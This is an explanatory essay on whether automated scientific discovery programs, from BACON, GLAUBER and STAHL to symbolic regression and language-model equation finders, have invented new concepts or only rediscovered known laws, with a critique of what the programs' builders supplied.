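# Conceptual novelty in automated scientific discovery, from BACON and Eurisko to robot scientists

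## What would count as a machine inventing a new concept?

Automated scientific discovery is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to do part of the work of science, such as finding laws in data, proposing hypotheses, proving theorems or choosing experiments. It began at Stanford University in the 1960s with DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. Today it includes robot laboratories and research agents that run on large language models. Some of these programs have only rediscovered what people already knew, while others have produced new results. It is less clear whether any has invented a new concept, meaning a new way of describing a problem that people or machines could then use. The answer depends a good deal on what the program's builders had already done for it.

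Kepler's third law of planetary motion shows why. Johannes Kepler, the seventeenth-century astronomer, knew of six planets. Suppose each is listed with its distance from the Sun, taking the Earth's as 1, and the number of days it takes to complete one orbit. Mercury has 0.387 and 88, the Earth 1 and 365, and Saturn 9.54 and 10,765. The cube of the distance divided by the square of the period is the same for all six. Finding this formula is a moderately difficult number puzzle for anyone who has both sets of numbers and knows that some formula relates them. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, mentions in *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?* that four of fourteen college students solved it without being told what the numbers stood for. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, a fuller account of this kind of experiment, puts the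 intelligence required at the level a student needs to do well at a good university.

Kepler had many kinds of observations and had to decide to compare a planet's distance from the Sun with the time it takes to orbit. BACON, a family of programs by Simon and his colleagues, found Kepler's law from a table that already contained just those two quantities. David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter raised this objection in 1992, and Harkness's *Salient Sentence Summary* highlights their complaint that BACON works only in "a world of hand-picked, pre-structured data". In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden argues that the great step came earlier, when Galileo and his successors asked whether mathematics describes natural events at all, a question BACON's builders had answered before the program ran.

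### Discovery as search

*Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (Simon, Langley and Bradshaw, 1981) argues that people make discoveries using the same steps they use to solve any problem, and that they solve problems by searching. *The Search for Regularity* (Langley, Zytkow and colleagues, 1984) describes a search as having one or more starting states, operators that turn one state into another, a way to choose which path to follow, and a test for whether the goal has been reached. In the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, who must cross a river in a small boat without anybody getting eaten, a state records who is on which bank, the operators are boat trips, and the goal is reached when everyone has crossed safely.

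The *representation* is the vocabulary used to state the problem, consisting of its variables, its operations and the permitted forms of answer. The *search space* is everything that can be built from that vocabulary, whether or not the program ever reaches it. A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb for choosing which step to try next, and an *evaluation function* is the measure the program or its user applies to decide which candidates to keep.

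An expert in a settled field hardly searches, because the field has strong methods suited to it. In new territory, only weak methods are available. A scientist can generate candidates and test them, change earlier candidates in whatever direction seems to help, or compare the best candidate so far with the goal and try to reduce the difference. Simon and colleagues find it ironic that revolutionary science therefore looks more like the fumbling of a novice than the calculation of an expert.

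A toy program shows exactly what role the representation plays. It starts with two columns of numbers, *x* and *y*. It can multiply any two columns it has or divide one by another, and it stops when it reaches a column whose entries are all equal. Multiplying adds exponents and dividing subtracts them, so every column it can build has the form *x*ᵐ*y*ⁿ, where *m* and *n* are integers. The search space is a grid of points (*m*, *n*). Boyle's law, that the pressure of a gas times its volume stays constant at a fixed temperature, is at (1, 1), and Kepler's third law is at (3, −2). If the exponents run only from −3 to 3, the grid has 49 points, and the program can try them all without a heuristic.

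Suppose the same search is run on data from a gas at fixed pressure and different temperatures. In an example from Langley and colleagues, the volumes at 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are about 2.36, 2.44 and 2.52. Each ten degrees adds the same amount, but no point on the grid expresses this simple law. From 10 to 20 degrees, the temperature doubles and the volume grows by about 3 per cent. From 20 to 30 degrees, the temperature grows by only half, so a law of the form *x*ᵐ*y*ⁿ would require the volume to grow by about 2 per cent, but it grows by about 3 again. More computing power would not help, because the law is not in the space being searched.

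A program that can also add a constant to a column can find the absolute temperature scale. When it adds 273 to each Celsius temperature, volume divided by temperature stays constant. Physicists use this scale for much more than this one gas. Ross King, who led the work on the robot scientist Adam, states the general rule in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026): "A scientist can discover only what its language enables it to represent."

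In *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987), Simon counts formulating problems and inventing representations among the tasks of science, and says that scientists search a space of representations much as they search a space of theories. He also grants that many major discoveries had to wait for a representation, such as differential equations, or an instrument, such as the thermometer. Simon and his critics therefore agree that the choice of representation matters, but disagree about whether making that choice is just another search.

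His evidence on that point was thin in 1987, as he acknowledged. One of his own discoveries explained a regularity in word counts: of all the different words in a book, about half occur once, a sixth twice and a twelfth three times. He found the formula by trying ratios of whole numbers, much as BACON would have, but he needed a picture to explain it. He imagined a cascade of pools, each holding the words that have occurred a given number of times. Each pool keeps its level because as much flows in from the pool above as flows out to the pool below. He could write down the equations from this picture, but he could not explain where the picture came from.

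A search needs a goal test, but Simon and colleagues concede in the 1981 paper that the target in revolutionary science is often vague. Just before Lavoisier, nobody could have said precisely what would count as solving "the problem of combustion". They answer that large problems break down into smaller ones with clearer goals. That is plausible for much of science, but it does not explain how anyone arrives at the right smaller problems.

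### Three kinds of creativity

Boden's vocabulary for these differences is still used. She calls an idea creative if it is new and valuable, and distinguishes three ways of reaching one.

*Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump, for example, joined two things his readers already knew about. *Exploratory* creativity works inside an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space, and finds out what its rules allow. A chemist explores by using a theory of how molecules hold together to work out another molecule that the theory permits. *Transformational* creativity changes the rules, so that previously impossible ideas become possible. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which meant that benzene could not be a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé opened up aromatic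 chemistry by proposing that the string could close on itself.

In the toy program, moving about the grid is exploration, and allowing the addition of a constant is a transformation, though a tiny one. Boden admits that there is no sharp line between the two. Any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that the old rules excluded, so somebody has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. The size of the edit is a poor guide, because letting a program add a constant takes one line of code but can lead to absolute temperature, an important concept in physics. It seems better to judge a change by what it makes possible.

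Boden also argues that other kinds of creativity besides transformation deserve admiration. Nearly everything working scientists do is exploration, including most of what Crick and Watson did. Transformation also isn't the hardest thing to program, since a program can contain rules that alter its own rules at random, as evolutionary programs do. In a short article for the magazine IAI, Boden says the key problem is relevance, or value, because random changes are easy to make but hard to judge.

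People still use Boden's scheme to describe current systems and to build theories. *Creativity in Machine Learning*, the van der Schaar Lab's 2026 summary of a white paper from a Cambridge research group, argues that today's models recombine and explore well but struggle to revise the formulation of a problem. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (Schapiro, 2025) is one of several attempts to express Boden's third kind of creativity mathematically.

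Boden's other distinction concerns who an idea is new to. An idea is *P-creative* (P for psychological) if it is new to the mind that had it, and *H-creative* (H for historical) if nobody had it before. The four students' discovery of Kepler's law in the unlabelled columns was P-creative but not H-creative, because Kepler had found the law about four centuries earlier.

### A four-step scale

A single scale makes it easier to compare the output of programs that work on planets, prime numbers and yeast. The steps below are ordered from the least to the most change in the representation, and each uses gases as the example.

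| Step | What the program produces | What that could look like for gases |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rediscovery | A result new to the program that people already knew | From columns of pressure and volume, the program finds Boyle's law |
| 2. New result | A fact, law, proof or design unknown before, stated in the vocabulary its builders supplied | From the same kind of columns, the program finds a law that no physicist had recorded |
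| 3. New term | A concept that the program defined itself and used in later work | The program assigns each gas a number of its own devising, and its later laws use that number |
| 4. New framework | A changed representation that nobody supplied and that makes further problems statable or solvable | The program starts to treat a gas as a cloud of moving particles, and questions about their speeds arise for the first time |

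The third step needs some caution, because new terms can be very easy to define. In the toy program, every column after the first two is a term that the program defined and may use again. Simon and colleagues distinguish such terms, which are plain arithmetic on the measurements, from *intrinsic properties*, which a scientist has to postulate and attach to an object, as physicists attach a mass to a block.

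Specific heat is a good example of the stronger kind. In the early eighteenth century, experimenters who mixed hot and cold liquids could not predict the final temperature when the liquids differed. Mercury, though heavier, changed it less than an equal volume of water did. The data had been in a standard textbook for some thirty years when Joseph Black, around 1760, explained them by giving each substance its own number, its specific heat. *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* (Bradshaw, Langley and Simon, 1983) describes how BACON, given data like Black's, introduces the same quantity. The program defined the term and used it in the final law, which meets the definition of the third step, but it was rediscovering a known concept. A single number on the scale would hide one of these facts, so a verdict has to record both.

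In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) use a comparable scale for physics. It rises from a new solution or capability, to a new equation or law, to a new mathematical framework such as calculus or field theory. In July 2026 they listed AI examples for the two lower categories, including protein-structure prediction and a formula for the concentration of dark matter, and put a question mark in the third. The scale has no separate category for a new term. They also warn that the categories blur. For example, the Schwarzschild metric is only one solution of Einstein's equations, but it led physicists to black holes.

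### Newness and change of framework are separate questions

When the question is what programs can do, the scale does not measure how impressive they are, and rediscovery does not belong at the bottom just because it adds nothing to knowledge.

Paul Erdős's planar unit-distance conjecture concerned how many pairs of points in a set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved it, and Shalyt and colleagues note that the disproof combined techniques from two fields of mathematics. The disproof is undoubtedly H-creative, but Erdős had stated the problem in terms every mathematician knew, and settling it did not require changing them. It is a new result, and by itself it is little evidence of whether the model could devise a framework.

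The opposite case is so far a thought experiment. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a test, known as the "1911 cutoff", that would train a system on nothing that contains general relativity, give it the observations physicists had before the theory and some consistency requirements, and check whether it arrives at principles like Einstein's. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) contains a variant with a 1905 cutoff and special relativity as the target. A system that passed would add nothing new to physics, but its success would be much better evidence of an ability to create frameworks than any number of solved conjectures, because the system would have changed the representation without help.

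*The Industrialization of Research* also gives the main reason to expect failure, which is that language models recombine what they have learned, whereas special relativity required physicists to abandon the concepts of 1905. Researchers can check this prediction by running the test, and Shalyt and colleagues cite a first attempt, *Machina Mirabilis*. They add that if systems can find simple theories in artificial worlds, or rediscover old ones, but still produce nothing comparable about the real world, the obstacle may lie partly in physics, where the remaining theories may be too complicated or too hard to test.

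The test is difficult to run fairly, though, because whoever sets it knows that an answer exists and which puzzles led to it. According to Shalyt and colleagues, Einstein began with abstract principles, including the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, and looked for confirmation in the data afterwards. If the examiner requires the machine's answer to be consistent with those principles, the examiner has already done much of the discovery.

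### Three checks

The same worry applies to every real program, and three checks deal with most of it.

Whether a machine has invented a concept depends partly on what its builders supplied, which is usually more than the data and the variables. Langley and colleagues explain that the user of BACON.6, a later version of BACON, specifies the forms of law it searches, such as *y* = *ax*² + *bx* + *c* or sin(*y*) = *ax* + *b*. Sometimes the data themselves contain part of the solution. Under Snell's law, when light passes from one medium into another, the sines of the angles of incidence and refraction keep a constant ratio. Simon and colleagues report that an earlier version, BACON.4, found the law from data that gave the sines. Someone who has only the angles must first think of using the sine, which is most of the difficulty.

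Another check is to ask who chose the output and who named it. Shalyt and colleagues remark that novelty is easy to produce in a large enough search space, and that the hard part is estimating which novel idea will be worth the effort. If a program prints a thousand candidates and its author publishes the striking one, the author has done the evaluation, and the credit has to be shared. BACON produces only a number for each liquid from Black's data. A physicist who sees that number labelled "specific heat" interprets it using two centuries of theory about heat that the program lacks.

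Another test is whether anyone, including the program itself, built on the result. In 1991 Karl Sims wrote a program that could splice whole image-generating programs together or nest one inside another, and it produced pictures completely unlike their predecessors. But it could not keep to a style, because the next mutation was liable to wreck it, so Boden doubts that the program transformed styles as well as single images. Kekulé's ring, by contrast, gave chemists a field to work in. A lack of followers is weaker evidence than it looks, however, at least in the short run. Ignaz Semmelweis's contemporaries reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands. For recent programs, then, this test can more easily support a claim to a new framework than refute one.

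The scale does not measure how independently a program works. King defines six levels of autonomy, from an ordinary computational tool to a system that picks its own problems, and insists on reporting autonomy separately from scientific significance. A system that runs its own experiments on a question somebody else set may make a more important discovery than one that chooses its own questions.

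### The programs in order

Most of these names and dates come from King's survey, and those from 2004 on are years of publication.

- 1960s: DENDRAL
- 1970s: Meta-DENDRAL, BACON, AM
- early 1980s: Eurisko
- 2004 and 2009: Adam
- 2015: Eve
- 2023: Coscientist
- 2024: ChemCrow, The AI Scientist
- 2026: Co-Scientist, Robin

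## How did BACON find Kepler's third law, and what was it given?

Pat Langley wrote the first version of BACON at Carnegie Mellon University. It is named after Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who thought science should work upwards from collected observations. Langley's 1977 conference paper, *BACON*, introduced it as a program that finds simple laws like those of the early physicists. Langley, Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow extended it until the mid-1980s, in versions numbered up to BACON.6, and described the work in their book *Scientific Discovery* (1987).

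The program needs only three rules to find Kepler's law. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, state them roughly like this:

- If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other and examine the result.
- If one rises as the other falls, multiply them and examine the result.
- If a quantity is nearly constant, propose as a law that it always has that value.

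BACON treats calculated columns exactly like columns of measurements, so it can apply its rules again to its own ratios and products.

For BACON.1 the authors made up three planets, with distances *D* of 1, 4 and 9 and periods *P* of 1, 8 and 27.

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

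Distance and period rise together, so the program divides one by the other. *D*/*P* falls as *D* rises, so it multiplies them to get *D*²/*P*. *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies them to get *D*³/*P*². This is 1 for every planet, so by the third rule the program takes it as a law. A separate check stops the program from re-deriving quantities it already has, for example by multiplying *D*/*P* by *P* and counting *D* as new.

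The search is short partly because there are few expressions to try. Miller and Banerjee (2025) rebuilt the program in a modern programming language in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*. With its complexity limit at the lowest setting that reaches Kepler's law, their version can form only ten expressions from two columns.

Three invented planets are also a weak test. Albrecht Heeffer, a philosopher of science at Ghent University, points out in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, a critical study of BACON, that *P* = (11/60)*D*² + (17/12)*D* − 6/10 fits all three exactly. He concludes that BACON.1 found Kepler's formula instead of this one because its builders had set up the rules to find it. The rival formula fails for real planets, since it gives Mercury a period of about minus nine days. But the suspicion about the rules has some basis, because Bradshaw and colleagues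 mention that they debugged the early versions mainly on data for Kepler's law, Ohm's law and Snell's law. Success on those three is therefore poor evidence that the rules are general. Other laws are better evidence, and Langley (1979), in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, lists several that BACON.3 rediscovered, including Coulomb's law of electrical attraction and Galileo's laws for the pendulum and for constant acceleration.

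### Six real planets

For each planet Kepler knew, BACON.3 received the planet's distance and a series of angles, measured at the Sun, between the planet and a fixed star. It was not given the periods. Each planet's angle grows steadily with time, and the program first found the slope *s* of that straight line, which is the number of degrees the planet moves in a day. It then compared the slopes with the distances.

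| Quantity | Mercury | Venus | Earth | Mars | Jupiter | Saturn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D* | 0.387 | 0.724 | 1.000 | 1.524 | 5.199 | 9.539 |
| *s* | 4.091 | 1.600 | 0.986 | 0.524 | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| *Ds* | 1.584 | 1.158 | 0.986 | 0.798 | 0.432 | 0.319 |
| *D*²*s* | 0.613 | 0.839 | 0.986 | 1.217 | 2.247 | 3.044 |
| *D*³*s*² | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.971 |

The slope *s* falls as the distance *D* rises, so the program multiplies them, and two more multiplications give the constant *D*³*s*². Heeffer reprints these numbers but labels the constant as if it contained *s* only once. On that reading the Earth's value should be 0.986, and Heeffer attributes the apparent misfit to BACON's tolerance for noise. The Earth does fit, because *s* is squared and 0.986² is 0.972. The formula is equivalent to Kepler's law because *s* is a planet's daily motion, which is 360 degrees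 divided by its period *P* in days, so *D*³*s*² equals *D*³/*P*² multiplied by 360².

BACON.4 was given the periods. The table that Simon and colleagues print for it, as data Kepler might have gathered, fits the law suspiciously well. For every planet except the Earth, *D*³/*P*² equals 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ to within one part in 100,000. Kepler's distances were much less accurate than that. His 1618 figure for Saturn, 9.510, is about a third of a per cent below the one in the table, which is enough to shift the constant by one per cent. Most likely somebody calculated part of the table from the law. The 1987 book says that the three made-up planets were "contrived to fit Kepler's law exactly", but the BACON.4 table has no such note.

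That matters less for the planets than it might, because BACON's rules tolerate small errors. In Langley and Zytkow's example of falling bodies, the program divides distance by the square of the time, gets values between 9.75 and 9.83, and accepts them as constant. Larger errors were an obstacle. Simon and colleagues say that BACON.4 could not cope with significant irregularity or retract a generalisation once it had made one.

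The later versions of BACON handle more than two variables with the same kind of step that led from angles to slopes to distances. They vary one quantity while holding the rest fixed, find a law, and then treat the constants in that law as new data. Langley and colleagues show how BACON.6 finds the gas law this way. At 10 degrees Celsius, the inverse of the volume is proportional to the pressure, with a factor of 0.000425. The factor is 0.000410 at 20 degrees and 0.000396 at 30 degrees. The inverse of this factor grows linearly with temperature, by 8.32 per degree from 2271.4 at 0 degrees. Doubling or tripling the amount of gas doubles or triples both numbers.

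The result implicitly contains the absolute temperature scale, since 2271.4 is 8.32 × 273. BACON.6 could reach this result, unlike the toy program of the previous section, because its user had included straight lines that don't pass through the origin among the permitted forms of law. The program found the number 273 itself, but not the idea that a temperature scale could have a different zero point.

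### Inventing mass

These methods need numbers, but an experimenter can swap one battery for another, or water for mercury, without having a number for the difference. From BACON.4 on, the program assigns each object its own number. These numbers are the intrinsic properties described in the previous section, and they are the best argument that BACON invented concepts.

Simon and colleagues explain the method with five blocks, A to E. An experimenter joins two blocks with a spring, stretches it, lets go and measures each block's initial acceleration. For a given pair, the ratio of the two accelerations is always the same. With A as the first block, the ratios are 1.20 for B, 0.80 for C, 1.60 for D and 1.80 for E. BACON.4 attaches these numbers to the four blocks as a new property. So far it has discovered nothing, since C's number is only the ratio measured when C was paired with A.

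Now the experimenter puts B in A's place. The ratios are 0.667 for C, 1.33 for D and 1.50 for E, and each is 0.833 times the number the program had already stored for that block. Nothing in the definition guaranteed this. The program arrives at the law that the accelerations of any two blocks are inversely proportional to their numbers, which physicists call masses. One number per block now replaces a separate constant for every pair, and the law also predicts the ratios for pairs nobody has tried. For example, C and D should give a ratio of 2.

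BACON arrives at Black's specific heat in the same way but takes longer. Langley and Zytkow describe six levels of experiment, in which the program varies the two temperatures, then the two masses, then the two substances. With water set to 1, it assigns 0.0332 to mercury and 0.456 to ethyl alcohol. The program bases these values on one constant in its equations, so they agree with that constant by definition. But they are also proportional to two other constants, and they still work when mercury replaces water as the first liquid.

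These terms are new in the sense of the scale, and they are not empty, since the data could have shown them to be useless. But they are narrow. The rule is to attach a number to an object whenever changing the object changes the result, so the builders had already decided what kind of concept an intrinsic property would be. They also told BACON.4 that the blocks were interchangeable. The term is not used beyond the experiment that produced it. Langley and colleagues write that in BACON "the laws are simply printed on a terminal screen".

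A small piece of supplied theory made BACON.5 much faster. The program assumes that if two objects play the same part in an experiment, the law will apply to both in the same way. Langley, Bradshaw and Simon (1982), in *Data-Driven and Expectation-Driven Discovery of Empirical Laws*, report that BACON.5 took 8,433 seconds of computer time to find Black's law from the data alone. Two shortcuts that reuse earlier results cut this to 2,200 seconds, and the assumption of symmetry cut it to 23 seconds.

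Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that the program would have almost nothing left to search for if it began with the idea that heat is a quantity, that it is conserved when liquids mix, and that temperature measures its intensity. They think Black probably had some such idea, because in his textbook he blames his predecessors for confusing the quantity of heat with its intensity. If so, he changed the way people described heat before he found the law, whereas BACON takes a much longer route to the law without making that change.

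### Acids and phlogiston

BACON finds only numerical laws, but chemists knew a good deal about reactions before they weighed anything accurately. Langley and colleagues wrote two programs for this kind of qualitative knowledge.

GLAUBER starts from facts such as "hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide react to form sodium chloride" and "sodium chloride tastes salty". It finds the item that appears in the largest number of similar facts, groups the things that differ between those facts into a class, and replaces them with the class wherever the data allow. In the published run, "salty" appears in four of the twelve facts, so the four salty substances become a class. Two more rounds produce a class of two acids and a class of two alkalis, along with the law that every acid reacts with every alkali to form some salt. Each class is only a list of members, and the facts were simplified for clarity,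 according to the published account. Still, a class that shortens several laws at once is a fair candidate for a new term, and chemists had already found these classes useful.

STAHL works out what substances consist of, and its best-known run goes wrong in an instructive way. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, the "matter of fire". STAHL's input is two reactions as chemists of the time described them:

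- Coal and air give matter of fire, ash and air.
- Calx of iron (iron oxide), coal and air give iron, ash and air.

One of STAHL's rules cancels anything that appears on both sides of a reaction. Removing air from the first reaction leaves coal turning into matter of fire and ash, so STAHL infers that coal consists of those two. It then removes air from the second reaction, replaces coal with its components and cancels the ash, which leaves calx of iron and matter of fire turning into iron. It therefore infers that iron is a compound of its own rust (the calx) and phlogiston (the matter of fire), as the phlogiston chemists believed. From two more reactions, involving sulphuric acid, STAHL infers that phlogiston is the same thing as "inflammable air", or hydrogen, as Henry Cavendish and others did in the 1760s.

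STAHL's ability to reach a false theory, that of phlogiston, makes it a better model of science than a program that could only reach true ones. But phlogiston was already in its input, because the first reaction lists matter of fire among its products. Langley and colleagues concede that their representation of the facts is open to question, and reply that chemists of the time believed something very similar.

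The same program, STAHL, also runs into a problem that called for a change of framework. Given certain reactions of mercury, it infers both that mercury contains calx of mercury and that calx of mercury contains mercury, which would make mercury a component of itself. Chemists resolved contradictions like this by drawing new distinctions between substances, and eventually by giving up phlogiston. STAHL could do neither, though its developers hoped that a later version would trace a contradiction back to the faulty reaction.

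### Did Kepler do it this way?

Simple rules can find Kepler's law in a clean table, and people use similar ones. Simon and Yulin Qin tape-recorded their fourteen subjects as they worked on the unlabelled columns. Four found the law, and a fifth came very close. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* reports that the subjects mainly searched through possible formulas, using rules of thumb like BACON's. The successful subjects showed no special creative process beyond ordinary problem solving. This is good evidence about what people do when they are given the right two columns and asked for a law, but it doesn't show how they would choose the columns. Most of the subjects failed even with the columns chosen for them.

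Bradshaw and colleagues claimed more than this. They call the third law "a product of pure Baconian induction" and say their simulations are meant to show that the program's steps suffice to make the discovery from the data that the discoverer had and used. Heeffer argues that BACON fails this test.

Heeffer accepts that BACON.3's planetary distances agree well with Kepler's. He objects that the angles do not appear in that form in *Harmonices Mundi*, the 1619 book that contains the law, but this is a minor complaint, since a daily motion and a period can each be calculated from the other. His point about method is stronger. Kepler had the necessary data for seventeen years. By his own account, the idea came to him on 8 March 1618, he rejected it after making a mistake in the calculation, and on 15 May he returned to it and found that it fitted. This suggests he was testing a formula he already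 had in mind.

It would also have been typical of Kepler, who believed that God had arranged the planets by geometry and harmony, and who in 1599 had calculated the sizes of their orbits from musical proportions. Kepler never explained where the formula came from, as Heeffer says, so Heeffer's conclusion that data-driven induction does not fit the discovery at all is too confident.

Refraction is a much stronger example for Heeffer's argument, because Kepler left a detailed record of failing to find the law. BACON.4 was given the sines of the angles. A note in the 1987 book reads, "we simply told the system to examine the sines". The table also includes light passing from a vacuum into water, though experiments with a vacuum were not feasible in the early seventeenth century. It has the law upside down, so that light bends away from the perpendicular on entering water. As a result, three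 of the sines are greater than 1, which is impossible, so nobody can have measured these numbers.

The refraction data that people really had would have led BACON to a formula other than the sine law. For centuries the standard source was Ptolemy's second-century table. For light going from air into water at 10, 20 and 30 degrees, it gives refracted angles of 8, 15.5 and 22.5 degrees, continuing up to 50 degrees at an incidence of 80. Each increase is exactly half a degree smaller than the one before. If *i* is the angle of incidence in tens of degrees, the refracted angle is (33*i* − *i*²)/4 for all eight entries. Heeffer found this formula with a curve-fitting program, and the tables for glass follow similar formulas. The sine law gives about 47.6 degrees for the last entry.

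An early form of BACON.5 looked for laws by taking differences between successive values, then differences of those differences, until it reached a constant. On Ptolemy's table it would have found a constant at the second round and stopped there, with a law that fit the table perfectly but was wrong. Heeffer argues that the table is so regular because ancient astronomers routinely built tables with steadily shrinking steps, so the "data" already contained a theory. Kepler used a nearly identical table by the medieval scholar Witelo, and wrote that Witelo must have adjusted his measurements to make the steps regular.

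In his own work on refraction, Kepler drew a ray entering water at three different angles and looked for two lengths in the drawing whose ratio stayed the same. He tried eleven ratios and rejected every one. Two others in the same drawing would have given him the sine law. Willebrord Snell, who found the law in 1621, and René Descartes, who published it in 1637, had both read Kepler's book, and Heeffer thinks it was their main inspiration.

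### What the BACON authors answer

The 1987 book replies that BACON.5 can reach the sines for itself "in a rather subtle manner". Heeffer explains that the authors gave the program the lengths of two sides of a right-angled triangle, and the ratio of those lengths is the sine. This is somewhat better than supplying the sine, because the program must still form the ratio. But it amounts to giving the program Kepler's drawing with only the useful lines left in, and Kepler missed the right pair when he had all the lines.

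The book argues that scientists with good data sometimes found the wrong law first because they accepted a loose fit, and that BACON would do the same if its tolerance for error started high and became stricter. Kepler's work on refraction partly supports this. His formula disagreed slightly with Witelo's table, and he told the reader not to worry about the difference. But his reason was that his own numbers progressed uniformly and Witelo's did not. He was correcting the observations to fit his idea of what a law should look like, and giving BACON a looser tolerance does not reproduce that.

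A broader defence is that BACON was never meant to be history. In 1982 Langley, Bradshaw and Simon wrote that they meant only to model how discoveries might occur, not to replicate the details of particular ones. The 1987 book also includes a guess that finding laws in data takes up only 1 to 10 per cent of a scientist's time. This defence answers Heeffer's complaint about historical accuracy, but it gives up the claim about Kepler. It is also hard to reconcile with the hope, expressed in the same book, that the great discoverers "would be pleased with this interpretation of their activity".

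The two sides are closer than the tone suggests. Heeffer accepts that discovery is problem solving, and has written a program that generates Kepler's eleven ratios and many more from one general hypothesis. But Heeffer rejects the view that the search starts from a table of numbers. In Kepler's book on refraction, it starts from a drawing and the conviction that some ratio in it must be constant. BACON has nothing that corresponds to either.

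### Verdict

All of BACON's laws are rediscoveries. Simon and colleagues said in 1981 that BACON.4 had found nothing new to science, and that until a program did, critics could claim that its programmers had implicitly supplied the knowledge. After inspecting the code, they judged it reasonably free of special assumptions. That seems fair for the rules but not for the tables.

BACON's intrinsic properties reach the third step, as new terms for concepts people already had. GLAUBER's classes reach it more weakly. STAHL's phlogiston does not, because it was part of the program's input.

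None of the three programs produced a new framework, and the best evidence for this comes from BACON's greatest success in chemistry. From the weight of each element in a standard volume of its compounds, BACON.4 obtained 0.0446 for hydrogen, 0.715 for oxygen and 0.625 for nitrogen. It found that the oxygen and nitrogen values are about 16 and 14 times the hydrogen value, which are their relative atomic weights. Simon and colleagues decided that the program still did not have an atomic theory. They suggested that it would need some internal representation of atoms, and perhaps also operations for rearranging them into molecules. When the group later built DALTON, a program that works out how many atoms each molecule contains, they supplied the representation of atoms themselves.

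## Can equation-finding programs choose their own variables?

BACON's users chose its input variables, and users of most later programs still do, but the later programs can try a wider range of formulas. For Snell's law, a modern program can start from the angles instead of their sines, because it can take sines itself.

Researchers call the method *symbolic regression*. It searches for a formula as well as the numbers in it, whereas ordinary regression only adjusts the numbers, such as the slope of a straight line, in a formula that somebody has already chosen. The program stores each candidate formula as an *expression tree*. In the tree for 3*x* + sin(*x*), the plus sign is at the top, one branch holds 3 times *x*, and the other holds the sine of *x*.

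Most of these programs search by *genetic programming*, which imitates breeding. The program starts with random trees and makes new ones by grafting a branch of one tree onto another or by changing a single node, for example from sine to cosine. It keeps the trees that fit the data best and repeats the process. A long enough formula can fit anything, including measurement errors, so the program also counts the parts of each tree and reports the best formula of each size. If the error drops sharply at one size and hardly falls after that, the formula of that size is the most likely to be right.

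More recent programs replace some of the random changes with educated guesses from neural networks trained on large collections of invented formulas, or from language models. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes LLM-SR, in which a language model writes the skeleton of an equation as a short program and a numerical routine fits the constants.

This help has been uneven. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026) compares several arrangements on textbook physics equations. Without a language model, PySR, a widely used genetic-programming tool, got 92 per cent of its predictions within a tenth of the true value. The score was 96 per cent when a language model steered PySR's search and 89 per cent when the model wrote the equations itself. These gaps are small compared with the variation between problems. On very small data sets, even BACON can outperform PySR.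 Miller and Banerjee gave their rebuilt version of BACON and PySR 27 noisy measurements that followed a form of Ohm's law, and only BACON found the right form. PySR did better on larger and noisier data.

### Deriving or remembering

Language models are trained on textbooks, so a correct equation may be one they memorized. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, tracked a model's error over repeated attempts at 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. The error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, which looks more like recall than search.

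LLM-SRBench introduces 239 new problems designed to prevent language models from reciting memorised equations. In 111 of them, a Feynman equation is rearranged so that a different variable is the unknown, like solving the kinetic energy formula for speed. The other 128 add an invented but plausible term to a known kind of law, such as the rate of a chemical reaction. The best system found the right form for 31.5 per cent of the rearranged equations. On the problems with invented terms, the best result was 28.1 per cent in materials science, while no system got beyond about 11 per cent in chemistry.

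Newer scores look much higher, but they measure accuracy, and a wrong formula can be accurate. Near zero, for example, *x* − *x*³/6 is almost equal to sin(*x*). Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *L2G-SR*, report formulas accurate to within 1 per cent for 43.5 per cent of the rearranged equations and for 68 to 100 per cent of the others, depending on the field. Their system fitted 89 per cent of the physics problems, but its formulas' expression trees differed from the true ones by about a quarter of the true tree's size on average. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) used GPT-5 to judge whether each formula had the right form, and every method it compared scored in single digits.

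The best evidence on memory comes from *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 118 problems from current research and first asked fourteen models to write down each published formula from a description of its variables, without any data. All fourteen could recall 11 of the formulas, and no model could recall another 46. The researchers then built a simulator for each problem and let the models run experiments on it. Each simulator followed a hidden law, which was the published formula with a changed structure, usually an extra term.

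Memory helped the models recover the published part of the law. On average, they recovered it in 92 per cent of the problems whose formula they all knew and 61 per cent of those whose formula none knew. Memory did not help them find the complete law, which they found in only 12 to 13 per cent of problems either way. GPT-6 was far ahead, finding it in 42 per cent of problems overall and 39 per cent of those whose formula no model could recall, so it does derive equations. However, AI agents proposed the hidden changes, which may have made them easier for another AI to guess.

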